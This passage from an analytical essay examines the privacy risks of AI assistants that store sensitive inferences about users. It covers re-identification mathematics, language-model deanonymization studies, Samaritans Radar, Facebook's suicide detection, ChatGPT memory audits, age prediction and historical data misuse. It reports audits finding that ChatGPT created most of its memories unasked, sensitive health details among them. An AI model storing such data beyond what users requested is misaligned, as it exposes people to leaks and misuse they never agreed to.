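A rough calculation makes the 87% less surprising. If 10,000 people live in a postcode area and their birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 29,200 possible dates and, with two sexes, 58,400 combinations. Each resident then has about an 84% chance of being the only one with their combination.

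Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, turned this reasoning into a general method. If p is the probability that a randomly chosen person has a given combination of attributes, and the population has n people, then someone with that combination is unique with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

It is hard to estimate p for a combination that may appear only once in the data. The method learns how common each attribute is and how the attributes vary together, for instance how often breast cancer occurs in men, and uses this to estimate the frequency of combinations it has hardly seen. With 15 demographic attributes, it predicts that 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique. For Weld, it gives a 58% chance that nobody else shared his birth date, postcode and sex. Sweeney's match had a 77% chance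 of being right, because even if two or three people shared those details, an attacker who found one of them might have found Weld. Adding that Weld had five children raises that chance to 99.8%.

Rocher and his co-authors found that releasing only a sample of records, without names, does little to protect people with unusual combinations of attributes. A common defence of such releases is that a matching record might belong to someone else, since most datasets cover only part of the population. They imagine an insurer that publishes records for 1% of its customers, and an employer who finds exactly one that fits an employee with breast cancer. Their method, using only a 1% sample of American census data, could usually tell when such a match would be right. When it estimated a more than 95% chance that a person was unique, it was wrong about 5% of the time.

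Personal preferences can serve as quasi-identifiers, just as demographic attributes can. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of each person's preferences. A shared taste for an obscure film is much stronger evidence that two profiles belong to the same person than a shared taste for a famous one. Chat logs also contain such distinguishing details, because people ask about rare illnesses, small towns and unusual jobs.

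### k-anonymity and its limits

A dataset is k-anonymous if each combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k records. To achieve this, a publisher can replace birth dates with age bands, merge small districts or delete unusual records. If k is 5, someone who knows another person's quasi-identifiers will find at least five matching records and has at most a 20% chance of picking the right one.

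However, this doesn't necessarily hide the person's diagnosis. Suppose a dataset contains five men in their thirties from one district, and all five have HIV. An employer who knows a man's age and district, and that he is in the dataset, learns that he has HIV without finding out which record is his. If four of the five had HIV, the employer could be 80% sure.

Stricter rules require each group to contain a variety of diagnoses. Some records kept for safety personalization cannot meet such a rule. For example, if an assistant keeps a list of users it treats as suicidal, everyone on the list has the same flag, so learning that someone is on the list reveals their flag, however large the list is.

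k-anonymity also requires the publisher to know which facts are quasi-identifiers. That is feasible for a table with six columns, but in a chat log almost any sentence could be one, and changing a birth date to an age band doesn't disguise an account of someone's divorce.

### Why minorities are the most exposed

A safety profile needs only a few fields to create more combinations than a large service has users. Suppose an assistant with 10 million users stores 8 age bands, 100 districts, 10 religions, 10 ethnic groups, 4 sexual orientations and 50 health states. The number of possible profiles is

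8 × 100 × 10 × 10 × 4 × 50 = 16,000,000

If users were spread evenly over these profiles, each user would have about a 54% chance of being unique. In practice, many people share the common profiles, while those with rarer attributes are often alone in theirs.

The next table compares two hypothetical users. One belongs to the majority on every attribute. The other is a lesbian with epilepsy who follows a religion shared by 1% of users, and half of the users in that religion belong to her ethnic group. Each row adds an attribute and gives the expected number of other users who match each of them on all the attributes so far, assuming that users are spread evenly across ages and districts.

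| Attributes known | Majority user | Minority user |
|---|---|---|
| Age band and district | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| + religion | 7,500 | 125 |
| + ethnic group | 6,000 | 63 |
| + sexual orientation | 5,580 | 1.9 |
| + health state | 2,790 | 0.01 |

The last two rows also use invented shares, which assume that 93% of users are straight and 3% are lesbian or gay, and that half have no health condition and 0.5% have epilepsy. The majority user is one of thousands, while the minority user is almost certainly the only one with their combination of attributes.

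Being unique puts this woman at risk only if someone knows enough to find her record. A colleague might know her age, district, religion and ethnic group, and might once have seen her have a seizure. On average, about 0.3 other users would match those facts, so the record the colleague finds will probably be hers, and it will show her sexual orientation. If the majority user also had epilepsy, about 30 others would match him on the same kinds of facts. His colleague would probably learn only that he is straight, which they would have assumed anyway.

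Storing less detail would make the woman harder to re-identify. If the assistant didn't store districts, about one other user would be expected to share her full profile, and her chance of being unique would fall from 99% to about 39%. But the assistant might need her district to refer her to a clinic.

In the condition for collecting an attribute, p and L are averages over all users. The calculation suggests that p is highest for people in small groups, and L is often highest for them too, because they face persecution or discrimination. Multiplying the two averages would therefore understate the expected loss, especially for the minorities the system was meant to protect.

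### Matching ordinary writing to people

Until recently, people who posted under a pseudonym were partly protected by how hard it was to identify them. Older attacks needed structured data or hours of work by a skilled investigator. Lermen's team tested whether language models remove that protection.

The attack summarizes what a person's writing reveals about them, searches for similar profiles, compares the best candidates in detail, and then estimates the confidence of the match so that it can return no answer when confidence is low. The researchers withheld their code and left the details of their search agent vague to prevent misuse.

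The first experiment used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to work out who each person was. It identified 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, so 90% of its answers were right. It declined to answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

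The second experiment started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The attack correctly identified 45.1% of the people (its recall) when 99% of its answers were right (its precision). The team's adaptation of the Netflix attack, which compared facts such as employers, cities and programming languages, achieved 0.1% recall.

People who write more are easier to re-identify. In a third experiment, the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match each user across them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A year of daily conversations with an assistant probably contains far more distinctive material than a list of films.

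The evidence closest to a chat log comes from interviews in which 125 scientists discussed their use of AI with an AI interviewer. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had published the transcripts after redacting some details. The team ran its agent on the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It correctly identified 9 and gave 2 wrong answers. Nobody had confirmed who the scientists were, so the researchers checked the matches by hand and acknowledge that they can't be certain of the true rate. Scientists may be unusually easy to find because they publish papers about their work.

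The Hacker News figures probably overstate the danger to people who are trying to hide. People who link a forum account to LinkedIn may not care much about anonymity and may have written more freely as a result. Tests that split one person's posts in two may also overstate the danger, because the halves may resemble each other more than a public account and a secret one would. Lermen and his co-authors acknowledge both biases and expect recall to be lower in practice, but argue that a careful attacker would be no more likely to give wrong answers.

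That argument depends on how many targets have a match to find. In the second experiment, all of them did. If t is the share of matchable people whom the attack identifies correctly, m the share whom it matches wrongly, f the share of unmatchable people for whom it gives any answer, and π the share of targets who have a match, then

precision = πt / (πt + πm + (1 − π)f)

Suppose t is 45% and both m and f are 0.5%. If every target has a match, 99% of the answers are right. That share falls to 90% if one target in ten has a match, and to 47% if one in a hundred does. The detector in the sleeping-pill example had the same problem.

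When few targets have a match, an attacker can require more confidence before answering. Lermen and his co-authors estimate that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their attack could still identify at least 9% of matchable people at 90% precision. To do this, it would have to give an answer for only about one in a million unmatchable people. They tested about 5,000 unmatchable people, far too few to measure such a low rate, so this estimate is much less certain than the main results.

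Misidentification can also hurt people. If an attacker attributes a chat log to the wrong person, that person may be blamed for someone else's drug use or outed because of someone else's relationships. They can hardly prove that the log isn't theirs without revealing more about themselves.

Removing the names from a safety profile or a chat log doesn't make it anonymous. Someone can identify a person by combining the fields in a profile with facts from elsewhere. A chat log may have no field for religion or health, but a language model can infer some of those facts from the text and search for a person who fits. Editing the text more heavily would help, but it would also remove much of what makes the logs useful to researchers. The designs discussed later, which collect less data, would also help.

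Some users will still be safe because they write little or say nothing distinctive, but a developer can't easily tell which users those are. Anyone can keep a copy of a published log and try again with a better model, so the risk may grow for years. Deleting the original after thirty days, which keeps p low for a private record, doesn't remove those copies.

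## What deployed assistants store and what users accept

Most of the experiments so far used invented users or benchmark questions, but organisations have also inferred sensitive attributes of real people to protect them. Years before ChatGPT, two organisations scanned social media posts for suicide risk, though they alerted different people.

### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014 Samaritans, a British charity for people in emotional distress, launched a free Twitter plug-in called Radar. According to Samaritans, Radar searched the tweets of people a subscriber followed for phrases suggesting that someone was struggling to cope. It then emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet, with advice on how to offer support. Nobody told the person who wrote the tweet or asked for their consent.

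Some of the strongest objections came from people with mental health problems. Many of them used Twitter to support one another, often using the phrases that Radar searched for, and they feared that people would censor themselves or leave. Bullies could also sign up for Radar as easily as friends could. Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days, apologised a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015. Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* (2015) quotes the charity's chief executive as saying that Radar "was not the right online tool".

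The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, rejected Samaritans' argument that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. The blog post *ICO: Samaritans Radar failed to comply with Data Protection Act* (2015) reproduces the ICO's letter. Radar had stored users' Twitter IDs, the tweets it flagged and a count of how often it had flagged each person. The ICO thought it highly likely that some of this was health information. It also pointed out that a tweet takes on a different meaning when it arrives in an email from Samaritans, because people take such an email seriously. The ICO concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the law, though it knew of no complaint showing that Radar had harmed anyone in the few days it ran.

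The letter also mentions press reports that only 4% of Radar's alerts were genuine, which would mean 24 false alarms for every real one. A helpline link might still be worth showing at that rate, but Radar instead told an acquaintance that the person might be in trouble. The alert was itself the exposure, so the probability of exposure, p, was 1 for everyone Radar flagged.

### Facebook's suicide detection

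Facebook began using machine learning to look for suicidal posts in 2017. In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, Rosen (2017) announced that the company was extending the system beyond the United States. The system scanned the text of posts and live videos, as well as friends' comments such as "Are you ok?". A trained employee reviewed anything it flagged. The employee could show the user a helpline number or suggest contacting a friend, and could call local emergency services only if the danger seemed immediate.

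Early versions of Facebook's suicide-prevention system flagged more harmless posts than reviewers could handle. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) explains that engineers solved this by training the system on posts that worried users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless, such as complaints about homework that used the word "kill". The system also used comments, since "Tell me where you are" tended to appear under the most urgent posts and "Call anytime" under less urgent ones, as well as the time of day and day of the week.

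MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) reported that Facebook's AI system had led the company to contact emergency responders 3,500 times in a year. Meta, formerly Facebook, made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025, although that figure seems to include posts that users reported. Neither figure measures how many of these people were in danger or were helped by the visit. According to Advisory Board (2019), a health care research firm, a *New York Times* review of four police reports suggested that the system did not always work as intended.

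The system also gave risk scores to people who were in no danger. Facebook told Business Insider that it kept scores for 30 days if they were too low to need a review, but it did not explain why it kept them at all. It did not answer when asked how long it stored the higher scores, which could do the most damage if leaked.

Facebook excluded the European Union from its suicide prevention AI. According to Advisory Board, the company said this was because data protection law there restricts the collection of personal health details. VICE News' *Facebook legally can't roll out its suicide prevention AI in Europe* quotes the original announcement, which said the system would eventually be available worldwide "except the EU". Facebook now says on its page that the EU is excluded "at present".

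In November 2020 Facebook introduced part of the system in the EU. *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) explains that the software could now look for posts that broke the rules on suicide and self-harm, make them harder to find and delete the clearest cases. It still could not send them to human reviewers, so its findings would not lead anyone to offer the person help or call an ambulance. This protected other users from upsetting posts but did little for the people who wrote them. The compromise seems odd, since the software was scanning their posts for signs of distress either way. Britain allowed human review from April 2022, after talks with its health department and data protection regulator, but at that point the EU had not. Meta's current *Suicide prevention* page says only that the company can use the technology to get people help "in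 many countries".

Meta is extending this approach to its AI assistant. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), parents who use Instagram's supervision tools get an alert if their teenager's chats with Meta AI suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. The alerts started in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. An employee reviews every flagged chat first, and Meta alerts the parents even if the teenager's intent is unclear. Meta is also building a way to contact the emergency services about users of any age who seem to be at imminent risk.

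Telling parents about ambiguous cases makes sense if they are likely to help. It is riskier for a teenager whose distress comes from hiding their sexuality or loss of faith from their parents. Even an alert that omits these details could lead to questions the teenager can't safely answer.

### What ChatGPT remembers

An assistant with a memory can collect many kinds of sensitive facts without anyone looking for them, whereas Radar and Facebook set out to find one kind. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited 2,050 ChatGPT memories in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, the study that Tech Times UK reported on. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who used their legal right to obtain their data from OpenAI and then donated it. Each user had at least 100 conversations, and 65 of the users had memories.

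To find out whether users had asked for each memory, the team searched the preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" or "forget". Only 84 memories, or 4%, followed such a message, so ChatGPT had apparently created the other 96% without being asked. The search would miss requests phrased in other ways and could wrongly count a programmer's request to save a file. But it would have to be wrong very often for users to have requested most of the memories.

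The team then had GPT-4o label every memory using the GDPR's definitions. It labeled 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing special category data. Among participants, 54% had at least one memory with special category data, and 35% had health information stored. These must be shares of the 65 people with memories, because the study also reports that 91% of participants had personal data stored, and 91% of all 80 participants would be about 73 people. If so, about 35 people had special category data in memory and about 23 had health information.

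The labels behind these figures are uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 100 of the memories by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time on average, across both kinds of data. Mistakes affect the count of people much more than the count of memories. If GPT-4o wrongly marked 1% of harmless memories as special category data, correcting those mistakes would lower the share of memories only from 7% to about 6%. But the participants had 32 memories each on average, and at that error rate someone with 32 harmless ones would have more than a one in four chance of being wrongly counted as affected. GPT-4o may also have missed sensitive memories, which would make both figures too low.

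In a larger follow-up, Kiran Garimella had GPT-5 label 12,112 memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. Garimella describes the result as a first pass that may contain errors.

| | Dash and colleagues | Garimella |
|---|---|---|
| Users with memories | 65 | 766 |
| Memories | 2,050 | 12,112 |
| Memories the user asked for | 4% | 0.6% |
| Sensitive memories | 7% | 0.7% |
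| Users with a sensitive memory | 54% | 6% |

The last two rows differ so much mainly because they count different things. Dash's team counted everything in the GDPR's special categories, including any mention of health. Garimella's figures are for a narrower group he calls "highly sensitive", which includes medical records, passwords, addiction, domestic violence and immigration status. About 65% of the memories he studied held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working.

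The exceptions can be very detailed. One memory listed six medicines, most with their doses, and another recorded a user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder. More than a quarter of users had memories that identified someone else, such as a child, a former partner or a colleague. Those people may not know the record exists, and they cannot delete it themselves. If an assistant remembers that a user's brother has HIV, a leak could harm the brother, even though the memory does not protect him.

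### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's policy against storing sensitive details unasked dates from February 2024, when it announced memory and said in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that it was taking steps to keep ChatGPT from doing so. The audit by Dash's team suggests that these steps often failed. About 144 of the 2,050 memories held special category data, and users had asked for only 84 memories of any kind. Even if all 84 held such data, about 60 sensitive memories were stored unasked.

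OpenAI promised to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, which is weaker than promising that it would remember none. Its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it, and suggests that they review their settings or use a temporary chat. This describes ChatGPT's behavior more accurately, but it leaves users to keep sensitive information out of memory themselves.

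Remembering health details can also help people. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a woman who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. An assistant that didn't remember health information would have missed it unless she had brought up the results again.

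Both audits studied memories stored as a list of separate notes. OpenAI now also offers a version of memory that keeps updating a broader summary of the user, and ChatGPT can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The summary that users see may omit some of what ChatGPT retains, so reading it is a less reliable check than reading the old list.

Removing a fact has also become harder. A user who wants ChatGPT to forget a diagnosis may have to delete the memory, the chat where they mentioned it and any file that contains it, and disconnect the app it came from. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up but doesn't delete the source. That could prevent an awkward moment in front of a relative, but it wouldn't stop a thief from finding the information. It might also lead the user to think the information was gone.

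### Medical records and advertising

OpenAI has separate rules for people who connect their medical records or health app data. Its *Health Privacy Notice*, updated in November 2026, says that the company does not use the connected data to target ads or train its foundation models. But if memory is on, a conversation that uses the records can create memories that shape later chats. OpenAI may also use such conversations to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.

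The promise about ads covers data from the connected account, but the notice includes no similar promise about memories that ChatGPT writes after reading that data. If the records show that someone takes antidepressants and ChatGPT saves this as a memory, only the copy in the records is clearly covered.

ChatGPT now shows ads to people on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, OpenAI asks these users for consent before it personalizes their ads. If they agree, it can use their past chats and, according to Digiday, memory. Users who refuse see generic ads, which can still depend on the subject of the current chat.

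OpenAI doesn't ask for the same consent before personalizing answers. Its European policy says it personalizes them either to fulfil its contract with the user, for example by following their custom instructions, or because it has a legitimate interest in providing a better experience. For safety alerts about teenagers, it relies on the need to protect someone's vital interests. The policy's table of legal grounds has no separate entry for data about health, religion or sexuality, although the GDPR requires an additional justification for using such data, such as explicit consent.

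OpenAI is more careful with hospitals. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the newer kind of memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter patients' health information when using it. This is because the contract that US health privacy law requires between a hospital and its suppliers doesn't cover the feature. But if a patient types a diagnosis into a personal account, ChatGPT may save it to memory without being asked.

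### Notes kept for safety

The safety summaries described earlier are the clearest case of a deployed assistant storing sensitive information to protect people. OpenAI tested them on simulated high-risk conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries.

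These results support the idea that a record of someone's recent situation can make an assistant safer without a diagnosis. But they are hard to turn into a value for the gain G because OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after the change, and a 39% improvement means much more if the model started at 60% than at 10%. The accuracy score also suggests that some notes contain mistakes. A false note that someone has been suicidal could make ChatGPT withhold ordinary medical information from them, and they might never find out why.

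### Age prediction

ChatGPT's age prediction is the largest-scale example described here of an assistant changing its safety rules based on a guess about who the user is. Age is not a special category under the GDPR, so the law restricts guesses about it less than guesses about health or religion.

According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may use the general topics a person discusses as well as the account and usage patterns mentioned earlier. Its prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at signup and can change later, so an adult who has used ChatGPT normally for months may be moved to the version for teenagers. That version reduces gore, sexual or violent roleplay and content about extreme dieting, and it has no ads. When the prediction is uncertain, the system applies this stricter version.

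An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor can keep the restrictions or prove their age through Persona, an outside company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or, in some cases, both. It deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults resented having to hand over more personal information to correct the system's mistake.

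If ChatGPT had 500 million adult users and wrongly flagged even 1% of them, 5 million adults would have to choose between the restrictions and the check. The harm to most of them would be modest, because they could still use ChatGPT for nearly everything and could fix the mistake in a few minutes. People without a suitable camera or identity document would find the mistake harder to fix.

This design would work much less well for the attributes that matter most here. Users can check in their settings whether ChatGPT treats them as under 18 and can prove their age with a passport, but no document proves that someone is not gay or no longer believes in God. To correct a wrong guess about their sexuality, a user would have to tell the company what it actually is, which would give the company a more reliable record than the guess. Displaying the guess in the settings so the user could check it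 would also show it to anyone who picked up their phone.

### How people react to inferences about them

Whether people accept such guesses depends partly on whether they know about them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. The study's tool extracted facts from a person's messages, drew conclusions from those facts, and linked each conclusion to the messages behind it. For example, someone who asked for help with a sick-leave note and mentioned finishing some work that evening might see the conclusion that they felt under pressure to work while ill. The tool prioritized conclusions that seemed likely to be sensitive.

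The participants rated 215 of these inferences. On average they reacted with more curiosity and interest than distress, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of the uncomfortable inferences were wrong or gave a distorted picture. Others were correct, but the participants wanted them hidden or saw no good reason for the system to have them.

Participants also cared about who would use the information. Even those who said they were very concerned about privacy were generally comfortable with the company that runs the assistant making and using inferences about them, but less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps having access. The study asked about using inferences to improve conversations, choose ads and let other apps act for the user, but not about refusals or warnings. Someone who likes ChatGPT inferring their taste in holidays might still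 object to it withholding an answer because it has inferred that they are depressed.

The sample was small, and everyone in it was willing to let researchers analyse their chat history. People with something dangerous in their history are presumably less likely to take part, so the average reaction probably makes inference look more acceptable than it is.

### How well people foresee what they reveal

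Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested whether people can tell what personal information can be inferred from a text. They surveyed 240 US adults and showed each of them four short texts. From each text, a language model could infer one of eight attributes, such as age, income, occupation or place of birth. Participants first estimated how likely it was that each attribute could be inferred. After learning the answer, they said how concerned they would be about including the text in a chat with an AI, then rewrote it to hide the attribute.

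The participants did only a little better than chance at spotting which attribute a text revealed. Nearly half were concerned once they knew, and their concern varied little by attribute. Rewriting the texts stopped a model from inferring the attribute in only 28% of cases. Rephrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective. Making details more general or ambiguous worked better.

ChatGPT was better than the participants at rewriting the texts, while Rescriber, a tool designed to remove personal information, was worse. Using ChatGPT for this gives its developer the original text, so it would make more sense for hiding an attribute from other people, such as the readers of a forum post.

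People would probably do worse in real life. Participants in the survey knew which attribute to hide, but a user who doesn't realise that a message reveals their religion has no reason to rewrite it. The sample was also unusually well educated, with about 74% holding at least a four-year degree, and most participants used chatbots several times a week or daily. However, the texts were synthetic online comments, and people may be better at noticing what their own messages reveal.

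### What people say and what they do

These studies mostly measure what people tell researchers, and behaviour seems to follow their stated concerns only loosely. Wang and Taft's team cite earlier research in which few people used chatbots' privacy controls, and many misunderstood what happens when they delete data or opt out of model training. In Garimella's collection, stored memories suggested that 11% of the 577 users he profiled relied on ChatGPT for medical advice and 8% depended on it for mental health support.

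One explanation is that people object to storage in principle but value the help more, in which case their behaviour is a better guide than their survey answers. Another is that they don't know what the assistant keeps. The studies give good reason to believe this, since ChatGPT wrote nearly all the memories without being asked and people can barely tell what their messages reveal. People who have never opened the memory settings haven't meaningfully accepted what is stored there.

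Chat logs are also misleading in the other direction. They over-represent people who are comfortable disclosing, because those who refuse to discuss their health or sexuality with a chatbot leave no record of refusing. Age prediction offers a cleaner test. The shares of wrongly flagged adults who send a selfie, keep the restrictions or stop using ChatGPT would show how much people will disclose to remove a safety rule they don't want.

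The evidence is thinnest for religious, ethnic and sexual minorities. Wang and Taft's table of participants covers gender, age, education and chatbot use, but not religion, ethnicity or sexuality, and they did not test those three attributes either. Surveys of this size would be unlikely to represent the people most at risk well in any case. If exposure would put 2% of users in serious danger, a random sample of 240 people would include about five of them, and a sample of 18 would have about a 70% chance of including none. Average responses could easily show broad comfort with inference even if that 2% objected strongly.

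The reaction to Samaritans Radar is still the closest thing to such evidence. The app was meant to protect people with mental health problems, who risked stigma if it exposed them. Many of them complained within days, even though a respected charity ran it and the tweets were already public. They objected largely to who would receive the alerts and to not having been asked.

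## Recorded cases of misuse of sensitive data

Samaritans closed Radar before anyone could show that it had harmed a particular person. Other collections of sensitive facts have led to blackmail and a public outing, and one helped the organisers of a genocide. In the cases below, thieves stole the data, companies found new commercial uses for it, states and opponents in lawsuits forced its holders to hand it over, insiders looked at it without good reason, or someone used it to single out or influence a person. These kinds of misuse need different safeguards. Encryption can protect a copied database from a thief, but not from an employee who has the key, and a company that promises never to sell a record may still have to give it to a court.

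None of these cases involves a safety profile that an AI assistant built. In the closest cases, a Finnish therapy company, an American counselling service and, in part, the dating app Grindr collected sensitive facts to look after people. The Dutch population registers and the advertising data are analogies, since nobody collected them to protect people. Chatbot logs are in between, because companies keep them for many purposes, including safety.

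### Theft and leaks

In 2018, someone broke into the patient database of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. The public learned of the breach only in 2020, when the attacker tried to extort money from the company and then from thousands of patients. According to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*, the database covered about 33,000 patients, and more than 24,000 people reported extortion demands. When many refused to pay, the attacker published therapy notes online. Many of the victims were children or people in treatment for severe trauma.

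A court sentenced Aleksanteri Kivimäki, who denies the crime, to nearly seven years in prison. Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Finland's Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal, and that police are now looking for him. Regulators fined Vastaamo, which went bankrupt, according to DataBreaches (2023).

Vastaamo victims can get between €1,000 and €2,000 for their suffering, depending on how sensitive their notes were (Piiroinen, 2026, *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon*). A developer who used these sums for L, the loss from exposure, would probably set it much too low, because they reflect what the Finnish system pays out, and many patients would presumably have paid far more to keep their notes private.

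Chatbot conversations have become public through the chatbots' own sharing features. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation through a link could tick a box that let search engines find it. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 such conversations in Google's results, some of them about mental health. OpenAI removed the option, saying it made accidental sharing too easy. A few weeks later, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, because its share button put them on public pages.

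In early 2026, 404 Media reported that a basic security mistake had given a researcher access to about 300 million messages from 25 million users of an app called Chat & Ask AI. Some users had asked how to kill themselves, the kind of message that safety personalization would act on. The company fixed the mistake after the researcher reported it.

### New commercial uses

BetterHelp, an American online counselling service, asked new customers whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts and whether they took medication, then matched them with a counsellor. During signup, it promised to use their health data only for limited purposes such as counselling. But according to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, BetterHelp sent email addresses, IP addresses and information from the questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. For example, it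 told Facebook which people had been in therapy so that Facebook could find similar people and show them BetterHelp's ads. It didn't limit what the advertising companies could do with the information for their own purposes.

BetterHelp settled the case in 2023 for $7.8 million, and the FTC's final order bans it from disclosing health data for advertising. According to an FTC staff post by Lesley Fair, over 7 million people were affected, so the settlement is little more than a dollar per person, although only paying customers receive refunds. The FTC also alleged that the advertising brought in tens of thousands of new customers and millions of dollars. A company expecting a penalty of this size might well decide that the practice was worth the penalty.

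BetterHelp also ran Faithful Counseling for Christians and Pride Counseling for LGBTQ people. For more than three years, it told people considering these services that their email addresses would be "kept strictly private". An email address collected by either service would suggest the person's religion or sexuality, even if they had never answered a question about it. Turning on a safety mode offered only to gay users would similarly suggest that a user is gay.

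Grindr is a dating app for gay, bisexual, trans and queer people. Users could share their HIV status and the date of their last test to protect their own and their partners' health, and in March 2018 the app introduced reminders to get tested. A few days later, BuzzFeed News, citing an analysis by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reported that Grindr was sending users' HIV status and test dates to two outside companies, Apptimize and Localytics. Grindr replied that the companies helped it test and improve the app and that it had never sold the information. It agreed to stop sharing HIV status with them. Nobody seems to have documented misuse of the data by either company.

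Grindr also passed on information about its users to sell advertising space. When someone opens an app, an automated auction called real-time bidding can offer the space to many advertisers at once, along with data about the user. In October 2026 Norway's data protection authority fined Xandr, an advertising company now owned by Microsoft, 92 million kroner (about €8.5 million) for its part in these auctions. Chen (2026), in *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million*, calls it a record penalty. Xandr can still appeal.

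According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000*, Norway's data protection authority found that Xandr had processed at least each person's advertising ID, IP address and use of Grindr. Using Grindr alone counted as data about sexual orientation, so Xandr needed valid consent, which Grindr had not properly obtained. Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, adds that Xandr blamed Grindr for the lack of consent and deleted documentation about its own use of the data while it knew of the investigation.

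The penalty concerned data from July 2018 to April 2020 and came almost seven years after the complaint. In October 2025, a Norwegian appeal court had also upheld a fine of about €6.5 million against Grindr for sharing data during the same period, according to PPC Land. Fines may discourage other companies, but they don't remove the copies of the data that advertisers received years earlier.

### Demands from states and courts

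Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept registers of their residents that commonly included religion. Officials had ordinary reasons for keeping them. In 1938, the head of the Dutch statistics office praised a new version of the system because it would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify local administration and help social research (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001, *The Dark Side of Numbers*).

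Germany occupied the Netherlands in 1940 and in January 1941 ordered everyone there with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. The form asked about the religion of the person, their spouse and their grandparents. *Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes, 2017) reports that officials in Amsterdam compared the answers with the population register, marked the cards of Jewish residents with a "J" and attached a clip to each card. J. L. Lentz, the Dutch head of population registration, used his office's system to create a national register of Jews.

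By late August 1941 this register contained 160,820 people. In a memo that month or soon afterwards, the German official Friedrich Wimmer recommended the register to the administration, the police and the courts. He emphasized that it was closely integrated with the ordinary population register, so changes of address would reach it quickly.

About 73% of Dutch Jews died in the Holocaust, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Seltzer and Anderson think the registers played an important role. They point out that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, and suggest this was because many refugees avoided registering.

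Croes (2006) concludes in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* that registration could make persecution easier but did not doom people by itself. Officials registered Jews in the same way everywhere, and as far as historians know, hardly anyone refused to register. Yet survival varied widely. About 12% of the 430 Jews in Winschoten survived, compared with 64% of the 326 in Tilburg. Across the country, German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews, although Jews of other nationalities were.

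That seems right, but Croes's comparison can't measure how much the registers contributed. Because they were the same in every town, they can't explain why survival differed between towns, but they could still have reduced it in all of them. The comparison with Belgium and France doesn't isolate their effect either, since those countries also differed in their occupation regimes, geography and resistance movements.

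Seltzer and Anderson list ten documented cases in which governments misused population data in major human rights abuses, or in which statistical officials tried to expand such data when misuse was very likely. They also warn about counts without names. Soldiers can use a table of how many people from a persecuted group live in each village to decide where to go. A company that published how many of its users in each small district were gay or Muslim could create a similar danger without identifying anyone.

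Demands for chatbot records have so far been much more limited. Racovsky's *ChatGPT como testigo* (2026) reports that *The Washington Post* found at least 12 American cases in two years that used chatbot histories as evidence. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) notes that opponents in civil lawsuits can seek these histories, as can the police. IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence* (2026) warns that the conversations lack legal privilege, the rule that generally keeps what people tell their lawyers out of court. People who confide in a chatbot may wrongly expect the same protection.

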